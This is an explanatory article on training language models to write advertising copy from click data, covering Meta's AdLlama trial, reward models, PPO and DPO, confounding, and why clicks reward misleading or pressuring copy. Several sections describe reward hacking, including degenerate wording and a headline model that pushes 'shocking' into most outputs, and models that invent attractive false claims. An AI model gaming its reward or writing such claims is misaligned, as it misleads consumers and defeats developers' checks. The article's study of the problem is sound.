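# Keeping language models honest when they write advertising and marketing copy

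## How language models came to write advertisements

Advertising copy is the written part of an advertisement: the headline, the few lines under it, the phrase on the button. For most of the history of online advertising, people wrote it one version at a time. Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent text, now write some of it, often by offering advertisers several rewordings of text they have typed in. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, cite a projection that worldwide spending on online advertisements would reach $513 billion in 2025, about 63% of advertising revenue across all media.

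Developers train some of these models on records of which texts people clicked on, so that the models write more texts like those. The records don't show whether a text told people something useful or left them with a false belief, so keeping the models honest requires something else, such as written rules and checks on the copy.

### From templates to language models

Software wrote advertisements before language models did. Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang (2023), in *Natural Language Generation for Advertising*, sort the research into three approaches. In the template approach, the software inserts a keyword such as "Vehicle" into a frame such as "Purchase Your Dream ...". The results are grammatical, but a person has to write every frame. Extractive systems take suitable sentences from the landing page, the web page that the advertisement leads to, which keeps the advertisement consistent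 with the page. Abstractive systems write new sentences, and most researchers turned to them once neural networks could write fluently.

A model that composes its own text can also invent claims. One group whose work Murakami and colleagues review found that roughly 5 to 10% of its generated texts contained material with no basis in the source. In 2021, another group added a term to its training reward to discourage attractive inventions such as "free shipping" and "official site". When the researchers left the term out, the share of texts with unfaithful claims rose significantly. Those models were primitive by current standards and their error rates are no guide to today's, but the phrases they invented were consistently things a shopper would like to be true.

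Training on clicks is nearly as old as neural copywriting. A system from 2019 was rewarded for writing texts with a high predicted click-through rate. Of the 24 papers that Murakami and colleagues selected for close review, all but three had at least one author from industry, so most of the public evidence comes from companies with a stake in the subject.

### The products in use in 2026

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, released its Text Generation tool in November 2023. The tool is part of Ads Manager, the software advertisers use to set up campaigns. The first version ran on a small model that Meta had trained to imitate rewrites of existing advertisements. The rewrites followed instructions such as "make actionable", "empathize" or "pose as a question".

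Use has grown quickly. The trade publication AdExchanger reported in mid-2024 that more than 1 million advertisers had used at least one of Meta's generative features in the past month. Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) reports that over 9 million small businesses use at least one of its AI creative tools. According to the news site PPC Land, the count for the first quarter of 2026 was 8 million, double the count about four months earlier. All these figures include image tools, so the number of businesses running model-written text may be much smaller.

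Google's equivalent is part of AI Max, a package of automated features for search advertisements. AI Max left its test phase on 15 April 2026, and half a million advertisers have adopted it, PPC Land reported, citing Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler. That number too is for the whole package. Those advertisers may not all have chosen AI Max themselves. *Google sets AI Max migration timeline for Search campaigns* (Adegbola, 2026) reported that Google would start moving older campaign features to AI Max automatically in September, and would move Dynamic Search Ads, an older automated format, next year.

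Meta and Google are asking advertisers for less and less input. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2024 that advertisers would eventually supply a business objective and a budget and leave the rest to Meta. *Google Ads tests AI-powered campaign creation using natural language* (Adegbola, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google was testing a campaign setup that starts from goals described in ordinary language.

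### The path of one advertisement

Suppose a small shop sells a child's rain jacket online for £40. The owner starts with a brief that covers the product, its possible buyers, the budget, and the measure of success, which here is a sale. The owner then types a first draft of the ad into Meta's tool, perhaps "Our new kids' rain jacket is here. Taped seams, £40."

The model returns several variations. The owner can select some, edit them, ask for more or ignore them all, and can run up to five versions at once. Jiang and colleagues note that an owner may also rewrite the original after reading the suggestions, so the model can influence advertisements whose exact wording it never produced.

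The platform's software, called the delivery system, then decides which advertisement each person sees. On a search engine, advertisers bid on keywords, and the platform picks an advertisement when someone's search matches. On Facebook or Instagram there is usually no search to match, so the platform relies on predictions about each person's interests. When an advertiser runs several versions of a text, Meta's system favours the ones that perform best. Meta said in July 2026 that it had also begun using language models in this step to consider an advertisement's content and a person's preferences together, so one language model may now write an advertisement and another may choose who sees it.

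An impression is one showing of the advertisement to one person. If the jacket advertisement gets 10,000 impressions and 200 clicks, its click-through rate (CTR), which is clicks divided by impressions, is 2%. A click opens the landing page, here the shop's product page, with the price, the details and a button to buy. Suppose six of the 200 visitors buy the jacket. Their purchases are conversions, the action the advertiser wanted, and amount to 3% of the clicks and 0.06% of the impressions.

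To learn which of two texts works better, the platform can run an A/B test, in which it randomly assigns people to see text A or text B, keeps everything else the same and compares the results. Suppose each text gets 5,000 of the impressions, and A gets 90 clicks (1.8%) while B gets 110 (2.2%). B looks better, but if the two texts were equally good, chance alone would still produce a gap at least that wide about 15 times in 100. Purchases are too rare here to compare. If A sold four jackets and B sold two, those sales wouldn't show which text sells better.

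Jiang and colleagues say they train on CTR because conversions are so scarce, and they treat it as a stand-in for what advertisers care about. In the example, the text with more clicks sold fewer jackets. With numbers this small, that is probably luck, but the same pattern would appear if B's headline made a claim that the product page did not support.

In ordinary delivery, the system shows each version of an ad to the people it predicts are likely to respond, rather than to a random sample as in an A/B test. A version's click-through rate in a live campaign can therefore reflect its audience as well as its wording.

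### Preference tuning in outline

After its initial training, a language model can continue almost any text plausibly, but that training doesn't aim to produce good advertisements. The developer can show it examples to imitate, as Meta did in 2023. The developer can go further with preference tuning, which uses pairs of texts written for the same job, with the better one marked. In the usual form, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the text they prefer. For advertisements, the preferred text can instead be the one with the higher click-through rate, which is how Meta trained its AdLlama model.

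The developer uses the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score texts. Training adjusts the scores until the preferred text in a pair generally gets the higher one. A wider gap between two scores means a more confident prediction that people would prefer the higher-scoring text. The copywriting model then writes texts, the reward model scores them, and each round of training makes high-scoring wording a little more likely. No person has to read the texts during this stage, which makes the method cheap enough to run at scale.

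A reward model's scores are guesses learned from past texts, and they become unreliable for texts unlike those. Without a constraint, the copywriting model could drift towards strange wording that scores well but would fail with real readers. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward for straying from the reference model, which is the model as it was before preference tuning. Suppose the reference model would open a jacket advertisement with "Last chance" one time in 1,000 and the tuned model does so one time in 10. The penalty for that shift is substantial, so the tuned model will keep using the opening that often only if the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

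The penalty depends only on how the tuned model's wording differs from the reference model's, not on whether it describes the jacket accurately. If the reference model already regularly wrote "fully waterproof", the tuned model can keep writing it with almost no penalty, whether or not the jacket leaks.

### Four parties and what each can see

| Party | What it wants | What it can observe | What it mostly cannot observe |
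|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | A model that people use and that does well on the chosen measure | Training data, reward scores, samples of the model's writing | Whether a claim about a particular product is true |
| Advertising platform | Advertising revenue, and users who keep coming back | The copy, the landing page, impressions, clicks, and any conversions that advertisers report | The product, and the evidence behind a claim |
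| Advertiser | Sales at a low cost per sale | The product, the evidence, its own campaign's figures, the copy it takes the time to read | What the reward model favours |
| Consumer | A product that suits them and matches its description | The advertisement and the landing page, and the product after buying it | The evidence, and the versions that other people see |

Meta and Google both develop language models and run advertising platforms. When a shop owner drafts copy in another company's general-purpose chatbot and pastes it into Meta's Ads Manager, the chatbot's developer cannot directly see the clicks on the ad.

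The platform profits directly from clicks. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that advertisers paid for 8% more clicks on Google's advertisements in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and paid 4% more per click. *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion revenue in the same quarter. A platform also loses if people learn to distrust what it shows them, but that loss builds slowly and is hard to trace to any one advertisement.

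Of the four, only the shop owner starts with the jacket and its test results. When owners wrote their own copy, they drew on what they knew about the product. When a model writes it, that knowledge enters through what the owner supplies at the start and the owner's approval at the end, so it is important that the owner sees the copy before it runs. Google added a preview of AI-generated text to AI Max only in October 2026 (Schwartz, *Google Ads Text Customization Asset Previews*, 2026). Advertisers can now see generated headlines and descriptions before they go live (MediaPost, *Google Gives Advertisers 30-Second Automated Ad Previews*, 2026), but a busy owner may not check each headline against the test report.

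A consumer who clicks on an ad for a rain jacket does so before seeing the landing page, and may not find out whether the jacket keeps the rain out until weeks later. If it doesn't, the consumer may return it or complain, but returns and complaints go to the shop and aren't part of the click data used to train a reward model.

### Persuading, misleading and pressuring

Three things can raise a click-through rate, and each needs a different remedy. Suppose the same jacket has taped seams, stayed dry inside for three hours of steady rain in the maker's test, and really will go up in price from £40 to £50 at midnight.

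"Taped seams, three hours dry in steady rain, £40" persuades with true and relevant reasons. A parent who checked every claim would have no cause to feel tricked. Advertising is supposed to persuade this way, and a model that gets better at it helps both the shop and the parent.

"Keeps them dry all day, whatever the weather" is misleading because the test doesn't support it. Copy can also mislead even if it contains no false sentences. "Three hours dry" above a photograph of a mountain storm would leave many parents with much the same false belief. If the jacket lost its coating after five washes, copy that quoted the test but left this out might do the same.

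The jacket advertisement "The price goes up at midnight. Don't be the parent whose child turns up soaked" contains no false claims, but it uses haste and guilt to pressure parents without telling them whether the jacket is any good. A fact-checker would confirm the deadline on the landing page and approve the line, so checking for factual accuracy doesn't protect against pressure.

These categories are not always easy to separate. A real deadline is useful to know, so "£40 until midnight" on its own is honest persuasion. Adding the line about the soaked child turns it into pressure. If the price were going to stay at £40 the next morning, the same text would also be misleading. The legal distinctions do not match these categories exactly.

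## Training a copywriting model on clicks, step by step

Meta trained its copywriting model, AdLlama, on click records. Jiang and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with performance feedback, where the feedback is clicks, conversions or other audience responses used as a training signal.

AdLlama began as a version of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Meta first trained it to imitate rewritten advertisements, as it had with the 2023 tool, but this time a larger model wrote some of the rewrites and contractors wrote others.

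### Building the pairs

Before Meta offered generated text, advertisers could already submit several texts of their own for one advertisement. Two texts from the same advertisement share an image, a title and a target audience, so a difference in their click-through rates is evidence of the wording's effect. Comparing unrelated advertisements would be much less informative, because people click on advertisements for restaurants and houses at very different rates whatever the text.

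Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that had at least 2,000 impressions on Facebook. They paired the texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate in each pair as the winner. This gave them about 7 million pairs of texts, all written by hand by advertisers.

### Fitting the reward model

To turn the reward model's scores for two texts into a prediction, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

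$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two texts written for it. The left-hand side is the probability that $y_1$ gets the higher click-through rate. The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives a text $y$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $e$ is the constant, about 2.718.

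Suppose "Taped seams, £40" scores 1.2 and "Our new jacket is here" scores 0.8. The difference is 0.4, and $\sigma(0.4)$ is about 0.60, so the taped-seams text has a predicted 60% chance of winning. Scores of 11.2 and 10.8 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

Training adjusts $\theta$ to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

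The winning text is $y_w$, the losing text is $y_l$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over them. The loss for the pair is 0.51 if the taped-seams text won and 0.91 if it lost. If it lost, training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. The formula uses only the order of the two click-through rates, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

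Jiang and colleagues also tried a reward model that predicted the click-through rate of a single text. It was worse at ranking similar texts, and the copywriting model's training depends on that ranking.

### Why the reward model was right only 57% of the time

The finished reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not seen in training, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy is low partly because many of the labels are wrong.

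If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.3% and 3.0%, roughly the gap that AdLlama later produced, the better one should get 66 clicks from 2,000 impressions and the worse one 60. But chance typically moves that difference by about 11 clicks in either direction. The better text therefore wins only about 71% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, and the worse text wins the other 29%. With 20,000 impressions each, the better text would win about 96% of the time.

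If every pair were like this one, even a perfect reward model would agree with only 71% of the labels. A reward model that recognised the truly better text two times in three would agree with about 57% of them:

$$0.67 \times 0.71 + 0.33 \times 0.29 \approx 0.57$$

Some real pairs have far more impressions or much wider gaps, and others have gaps too small to matter, so we can't tell from the 57% figure alone how good the reward model was.

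Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), most of them at Alibaba, measured the effect of noisy labels in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*. They trained models on pairs of product titles from a large shopping platform and tested them all on pairs with plenty of views. The model trained on products with at most 100 page views picked the winner 52.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 54.9% when the training products had 101 to 500 views, and to 57.6% when they had more than 500.

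Other attempts to predict clicks from text have had mixed results. In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) used headline tests from the news site Upworthy, and their fine-tuned models did only marginally better than chance. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024) reports a better result, 66.85% accuracy, for email subject lines at the neighbourhood social network Nextdoor. But each pair in that data contained one line from a simple rule-based system and one from ChatGPT. If one source usually won, the reward model could have scored well partly by recognising the source.

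A reward model with 57% accuracy can still be useful. Training pushes the copywriting model in the same direction over many thousands of texts, so a weak preference that is right on average adds up, as does any consistent error in the scores.

The same arithmetic shows why Meta trained on clicks. If 2% of clicks lead to a purchase, 2,000 impressions produce about 60 clicks and roughly one purchase. If both texts convert clicks equally well, the better one gets more purchases in about 39% of comparisons, fewer in 34%, and the same number in 27%. Labels based on purchases would therefore be little better than chance. To make them as reliable as the click labels, each text would need about 100,000 impressions, 50 times as many.

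### Training the writer

With the reward model fixed, Jiang and colleagues trained the writer to maximise this quantity:

$$\max_{\pi_\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}',\; y\sim\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}\big[\, r_\theta(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x),\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y)\,\big]$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\pi_\phi$ | The copywriting model, seen as a set of probabilities for all the texts it might write; $\phi$ stands for its parameters |
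| $x\sim\mathcal{D}'$ | A prompt drawn from a second dataset, which contains about 5.5 million advertisement texts |
| $y\sim\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ | A text that the copywriting model writes for that prompt |
| $\mathbb{E}$ | The average over many prompts and texts |
| $r_\theta(x,y)$ | The reward model's score for the text |
| $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | The reference model, which is the writer before preference tuning |
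| $\mathrm{KL}[\ldots]$ | The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the writer's probabilities have moved from the reference model's; the dot stands for all possible texts |
| $\beta$ | The weight on that movement; a larger $\beta$ keeps the writer closer to the reference model |
| $\mathrm{length}(y)$ | The number of tokens in the text; tokens are words or pieces of words |
| $\alpha$ | The cost of each extra token |

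The length penalty is there because the writer's texts otherwise tended to grow too long.

In an invented example, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.002. A jacket text that opens with "Last chance" scores 1.5, but the writer is now 100 times as likely to produce it as the reference model was. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so the first penalty is 0.46. The text is 60 tokens long, so the length penalty is 0.12, which leaves 0.92. A plainer 40-token text scores only 1.2, but the writer is just twice as likely to produce it as the reference model was. Its penalties are 0.07 and 0.08, which leaves 1.05. Training would favour the plainer text even though the reward model ranks it lower.

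The team trained the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. After each batch of texts, PPO raises the probability of texts that received a higher reward than expected and lowers the probability of the others. It keeps each change small because one batch is a noisy sample and a large one could ruin the model.

Nothing in the formula checks the text against the product.

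### Reward model overoptimisation

PPO could keep raising the scores for as long as the team ran it, but after a certain number of steps, Jiang and colleagues saw the text become worse, with irrelevant and repetitive wording. They attribute this to overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, in which training exploits the reward model's mistakes. The penalty for straying from the reference model was not enough to prevent it.

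The remedy was to stop training at the right point by choosing among checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. To help choose, the team trained a separate evaluation reward model on a different part of the data. If a text's score rises under the training reward model but not under the evaluation model, the gain probably comes from a quirk of the training reward model. The team also asked people to compare a small number of texts.

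These checks catch gibberish well but are weaker against attractive false claims, because both reward models were trained on the same kind of click data. If "free shipping" draws clicks across millions of advertisements, both models will score it highly, even for a shop that charges for postage. A person who sees only the text can't tell that the claim is false either.

Overoptimised text can also be fluent. *From What Works to Why It Works*, a paper on training models to write marketing content, reports in its abstract that standard fine-tuning on A/B-test results raised the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. The training also increased hyperbole and narrowed the vocabulary. "Shocking" may well have helped some headlines in the tests, but readers who see it in nearly half of all headlines will soon stop reacting to it. As a remedy, the paper proposes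 giving the model tested explanations of why content engages people, such as curiosity, along with the test results.

A company can skip PPO and use the reward model only to choose among finished texts, as Nextdoor did with its email subject lines. *Let AI Entertain You* (2023) reports that fine-tuning the generator mostly taught it to copy the rule-based lines, so the team generated subject lines with ordinary ChatGPT and used the reward model to select from them. The final system improved the reported measures by 0.4% to 1% over the rule-based lines.

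The more candidates a system generates, the more likely it is that the top-ranked text is one the reward model has scored too highly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, selecting too hard on an imperfect score must eventually make the results worse, and it proposes a way to find the point at which to stop.

### The 2024 trial

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Jiang and colleagues tested AdLlama with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. They randomly assigned 17,217 to AdLlama and the other 17,632 to the imitation model. Both models came from the same base model, and the main difference was that AdLlama had also been trained on clicks.

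The team counted clicks and impressions in Facebook's mobile feed for all the direct-response advertisements that each advertiser created during the trial, including those with text the advertisers wrote themselves. Direct-response advertisements ask people to act immediately, such as by buying something or signing up.

Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate of about 3.3%, compared with about 3.1% for those with the imitation model, a relative increase of 6.7%. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear about 3% of the time (p = 0.03). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the relative increase from just under 1% to about 13%, so the trial gives good evidence of a gain but only a rough idea of its size. Dividing total clicks by total impressions, without adjusting for advertisers' past performance and other characteristics,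 gave 3.04% for the imitation model and 3.44% for AdLlama.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations (19.9 on average, against 16.8), but about the same number of advertisements. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions more. The additional variations may also account for some of the extra clicks, because they give Meta's delivery system more to choose from. The trial doesn't separate this effect from the effect of better wording.

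The trial did not measure conversions, sales, returns or complaints, and nobody checked whether the advertisements were accurate. The paper claims a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but that depends on what people buy after they click. Accuracy was a reasonable concern, because Jiang and colleagues report that in the imitation model's training data, examples written by the larger model contained more hallucinations, or invented content, than examples written by people. All the authors worked at Meta when they did the research.

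The trial shows that training on clicks can produce advertisements that more people click on. The 6.7% rise could have come from clearer and more relevant copy, more exaggerated copy, or both.

### Old advertisements or the model's own

Meta trained AdLlama once, on past advertisements. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Meta could feed the results of AdLlama's own advertisements back into training, so that later versions could follow new trends and try styles that no advertiser had used.

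For each of 200,000 products, Chen and colleagues had their model write five titles, each in the style of a different successful example. The platform showed these million titles alongside the human-written ones for two weeks, using 5% of its traffic. Whenever a generated title got a higher click-through rate than the human title, the two became a training pair. This gave 500,000 pairs.

The team thought click data too noisy and slow to train a reliable reward model, so it used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the writer on the pairs directly. The loss for one pair is

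$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Each fraction divides the writer's probability for a title by the reference model's probability for the same title. The loss falls when the writer raises the winner's probability by a larger factor than the loser's. A smaller $\beta$ lets the writer move further from the reference model, as in Meta's formula.

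Chen and colleagues dealt with noise by giving some pairs more weight. They ran a duplicate of the live test, with the same titles and the same share of traffic. A pair got full weight if the same title won both tests and half weight otherwise. They also gave more weight to pairs with a larger gap in click-through rate.

In a new two-week test on a million other products, the model's titles got 4.76% more clicks per view than the human titles. Ordinary DPO, without the weights, gained 3.48%. An untrained model that only followed a prompt did 9.83% worse than the human titles, so fluency doesn't explain most of the trained model's advantage over it. When the platform used the trained model across all its traffic, the gain was 1.11%.

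This was still one round of testing followed by one round of training. In *Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs*, Barro, Stradi and colleagues (2026) describe a system that learns continually by repeatedly writing a batch of advertisements, setting prices, observing who buys and updating itself. They have tested it only on simulated buyers.

A company can also use live results to choose among texts without retraining the model that writes them. Ye and colleagues propose a system that starts with a model's prediction of which headline is best. It then shows the headlines that do well to more readers, while still showing some readers headlines whose performance is uncertain. In simulations with the Upworthy data, this system got more clicks than a standard A/B test.

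Fresh feedback would correct some of the reward model's errors. People don't click on repetitive nonsense, so a copywriting model that started producing it would soon get lower scores. But false claims that attract clicks would still be rewarded in every round, and the company would have less time to notice them between updates.

### Randomised tests or ordinary logs

A company that has never run an A/B test probably still has years of logs of which texts it published and how they did. Such logs cost little but can mislead. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) gives the example of holiday listings. Listings with "affordable" in the title may get more bookings because the homes are cheap. A model trained on those records could learn that the word itself attracts guests, and use it to describe a luxury property. Price is then a confounder, which means it affects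 both the wording and the result. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) likewise argues that developers need to ask what a text caused, rather than what tended to happen when it appeared.

Loghmani demonstrated the danger with answers from an online forum for academics. Answers posted on Mondays got higher scores, probably because more people visited the site early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained models on the result. A model trained only to imitate the answers wrote "Happy" in 13.7% of its own, about as often as the data would suggest. After DPO on pairs in which the higher-scoring answer was preferred, the figure was 21.2%. The training reinforced the greeting because it was more common in higher-scoring answers, even though it hadn't made them better.

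A randomised test removes this problem because chance decides who sees which text. *Causal Alignment* (Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra, 2024) takes this approach to marketing content. Lee calls the trained model a "policy improvement operator", meaning that it takes an existing text and returns one that should perform better. According to Loghmani, the model's email subject lines got higher click-through rates than human-written ones. Speaking to marketers in February 2026, Sudhir called fine-tuning on A/B-test results the "standard solution" for making generated content engaging (*Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, 2026).

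Logs still contain useful information. Loghmani trained one model on pairs from Upworthy's randomised headline tests and another on single headlines with their click-through rates, as an ordinary log would record them. The model trained on randomised pairs reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.82 and the other reached 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The second model had about a quarter as many headlines to learn from, which may explain some of the gap.

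To correct for confounding, Loghmani estimates how much of each result came from a known cause, such as price, and subtracts that amount before training. This worked well in simulations, but it can't remove the effect of a cause that the company hasn't recorded.

Meta's pairs fall somewhere between a randomised test and a log. Both texts in a pair have the same image and targeting, but the feature that supplied the data also optimises the texts while testing them. A text could therefore win because of who saw it, a problem that marketing researchers call divergent delivery. Braun, who studied the problem with Eric Schwartz, warns in *Finalist for Best Paper Award* (2026) that it can make a platform's A/B tests misleading. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues find in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) that advertisers can reduce the problem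 enough to compare texts usefully. That finding helps a company planning new tests more than one training on old records.

### Clicks, purchases, returns or repeat custom

What counts as a good advertisement depends on the choice of signal. Suppose the jacket advertisement gets 100,000 impressions, and 3% of them lead to clicks. Suppose also that 2% of clicks lead to a purchase, 10% of buyers return the jacket, and 20% of buyers later buy something else from the shop.

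| Signal | Number in the example | When it is known | Likely effect of falsely calling the jacket waterproof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 3,000 | Within seconds | More clicks |
| Purchases | 60 | Within hours or days | Probably more purchases, unless the landing page corrects the claim |
| Returns | 6 | After weeks | More returns |
| Repeat purchases | 12 | After months | Fewer repeat purchases |

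Returns and repeat purchases are the signals most likely to count against a false claim, but they are also the rarest and the slowest to arrive. In Meta's data, an ad text with only a few thousand impressions could not have produced enough of either to compare.

Training on purchases is better than on clicks in one respect, because it doesn't reward an advertisement that attracts people who leave as soon as they see the price. It still rewards a false claim that people believe until the parcel arrives. Barro and colleagues train on revenue, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In a simulator built from real marketplace data, training the copywriting model raised expected revenue by 5.81%. The simulated buyers only decide whether to buy, and can't discover later that the advertisement was wrong.

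When there are too few purchases to train on, a developer can instead use conversion rates predicted by a model trained on many advertisements. Barro and colleagues cite a 2026 system by Wang and colleagues that combines predicted conversion rates with scores for quality and diversity. This gives every text a usable score, but the score is again a prediction whose errors training can exploit.

Revenue figures also need careful interpretation. The platform in the study by Chen and colleagues earned 1.02% more revenue per thousand impressions with the new titles, almost the same as the rise in clicks. If its advertisers pay per click, revenue would rise with clicks even if shoppers bought no more than before.

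Kath Pay, co-founder of the Holistic Email Academy, says in EMARKETER's *AI can optimize email campaigns* that companies often end email tests too early, run them on too few people, or look only at short-term engagement. If a company trained a model on such tests, all the copy the model wrote would reflect the same mistakes.

A developer could train the model on clicks, which are plentiful, and use returns to decide whether to release it. Six returns are little evidence about the text for one jacket, but a randomised trial that compared the old writer with the new one on pooled returns from 10,000 products could reveal a problem. An online marketplace that takes the payments and handles the returns could run this comparison with its own records, whereas Meta would need shops to send it the data.

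## What a click reward selects for

People click on an advertisement before they have seen the product page or used the product, so training on clicks favours copy that makes them expect something good. This is often useful to them, as when a parent who needs a rain jacket sees an advertisement that makes it obvious the shop sells rain jackets.

### Where clicks and consumers' interests diverge

An advertisement can get more clicks while serving consumers worse, even if it makes no false claim. Putting "£40" in the jacket advertisement helps a parent who can spend only £25 to scroll past, but the advertisement loses a click. Stating sizes, age limits or delivery areas can have the same effect. Unless such facts attract more people than they put off, training on clicks will tend to remove them from the copy.

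Whether a false claim leads to a return or a complaint depends partly on when a buyer can check it. Economists call the jacket's colour a search quality, because a buyer can check it before paying. Whether the jacket leaks is an experience quality, which becomes clear only in use. Credence qualities remain uncertain even after use. Someone who takes a vitamin pill and stays well all winter will never know whether the pill helped. A false claim about the pill may therefore never lead to a return or a complaint, and even a developer who collected every available signal would have nothing to correct the model with.

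When buyers do find out, their opinions can change sharply. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, gave each of 200 people one of two chatbots to help them shop for products with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The researchers had trained both chatbots on ratings from a simulated shopper. This simulated shopper rated one chatbot straight after the conversation and the other after learning how the purchase turned out.

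Before they knew the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After the researchers told buyers whether their product had the feature, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's stayed about the same at 3.71. The regret rate, which counts buyers who chose to return the product, was 64% with the first chatbot and 23% with the second. The early ratings did not distinguish the good adviser from the bad one, and people click on an advertisement even earlier than the point at which these ratings were given.

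### When returns and reviews keep sellers honest

A common reply is that sellers who mislead people pay for it later in returns, bad reviews and lost repeat custom. Whether they do depends on the product and the shop. Suppose the jacket shop makes £12 on each sale that a customer keeps and on each later purchase, and loses £6 on each return. Suppose also that calling the jacket waterproof, which it isn't, raises sales from 60 to 72. Leaving out the cost of the advertising, the results might look like this:

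| Situation | Copy | Buyers | Returns | Later purchases | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers find out quickly, and the shop relies on repeat custom | Honest | 60 | 6 | 12 | £756 |
| | False | 72 | 18 | 4 | £588 |
| Buyers find out too late to return the jacket, and the shop has no repeat custom | Honest | 60 | 6 | 0 | £612 |
| | False | 72 | 7 | 0 | £738 |

The reply holds best for established shops selling things people buy often and can judge soon after delivery. It also applies to shops with few repeat customers if buyers can recognise the problem and future buyers read about it in reviews. It fails for credence qualities, and it is weak for sellers who can close a shop and reopen under a new name.

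Advertisers who pay per click have a more immediate reason to avoid some false claims, because they pay for visitors who leave when the product page contradicts the advertisement. This discourages false claims about price or colour, but not about whether the product leaks, since the page can repeat that claim.

Even when these pressures work, they affect the seller, not the model. A shop owner who traces a jump in returns to a phrase may stop using it, but the phrase's earlier clicks still count as a success in the training data. None of the filters Jiang and colleagues describe for AdLlama's data is based on returns or repeat purchases, so a seller who lost every customer within a year could still have supplied winning texts.

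### How training multiplies a small advantage

Suppose the reward model gives misleading texts slightly higher scores, perhaps because a claim that draws clicks for honest sellers is false for this one. The training objective determines how much more often the tuned model will write them. For one prompt $x$, with any length penalty counted as part of the reward, that objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

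The second sum is the KL divergence, written out in full. To find the best possible $\pi$, define a new distribution that multiplies each text's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

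$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Putting this expression for $r$ into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi(\cdot\mid x),\, \pi^*(\cdot\mid x)] + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. The result is much older than language models. Physicists know the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

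A smaller $\beta$ makes the exponential steeper. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the tuned model writes only the highest-scoring texts among those the reference model could have written.

Now sort the possible texts into honest and misleading ones. Let $m$ be the misleading share in the reference model's output, and suppose that all honest texts get the same score and all misleading texts score higher by $d$. When we divide the misleading probability by the honest one, $Z(x)$ cancels:

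$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = \frac{m}{1-m}\; e^{d/\beta}$$

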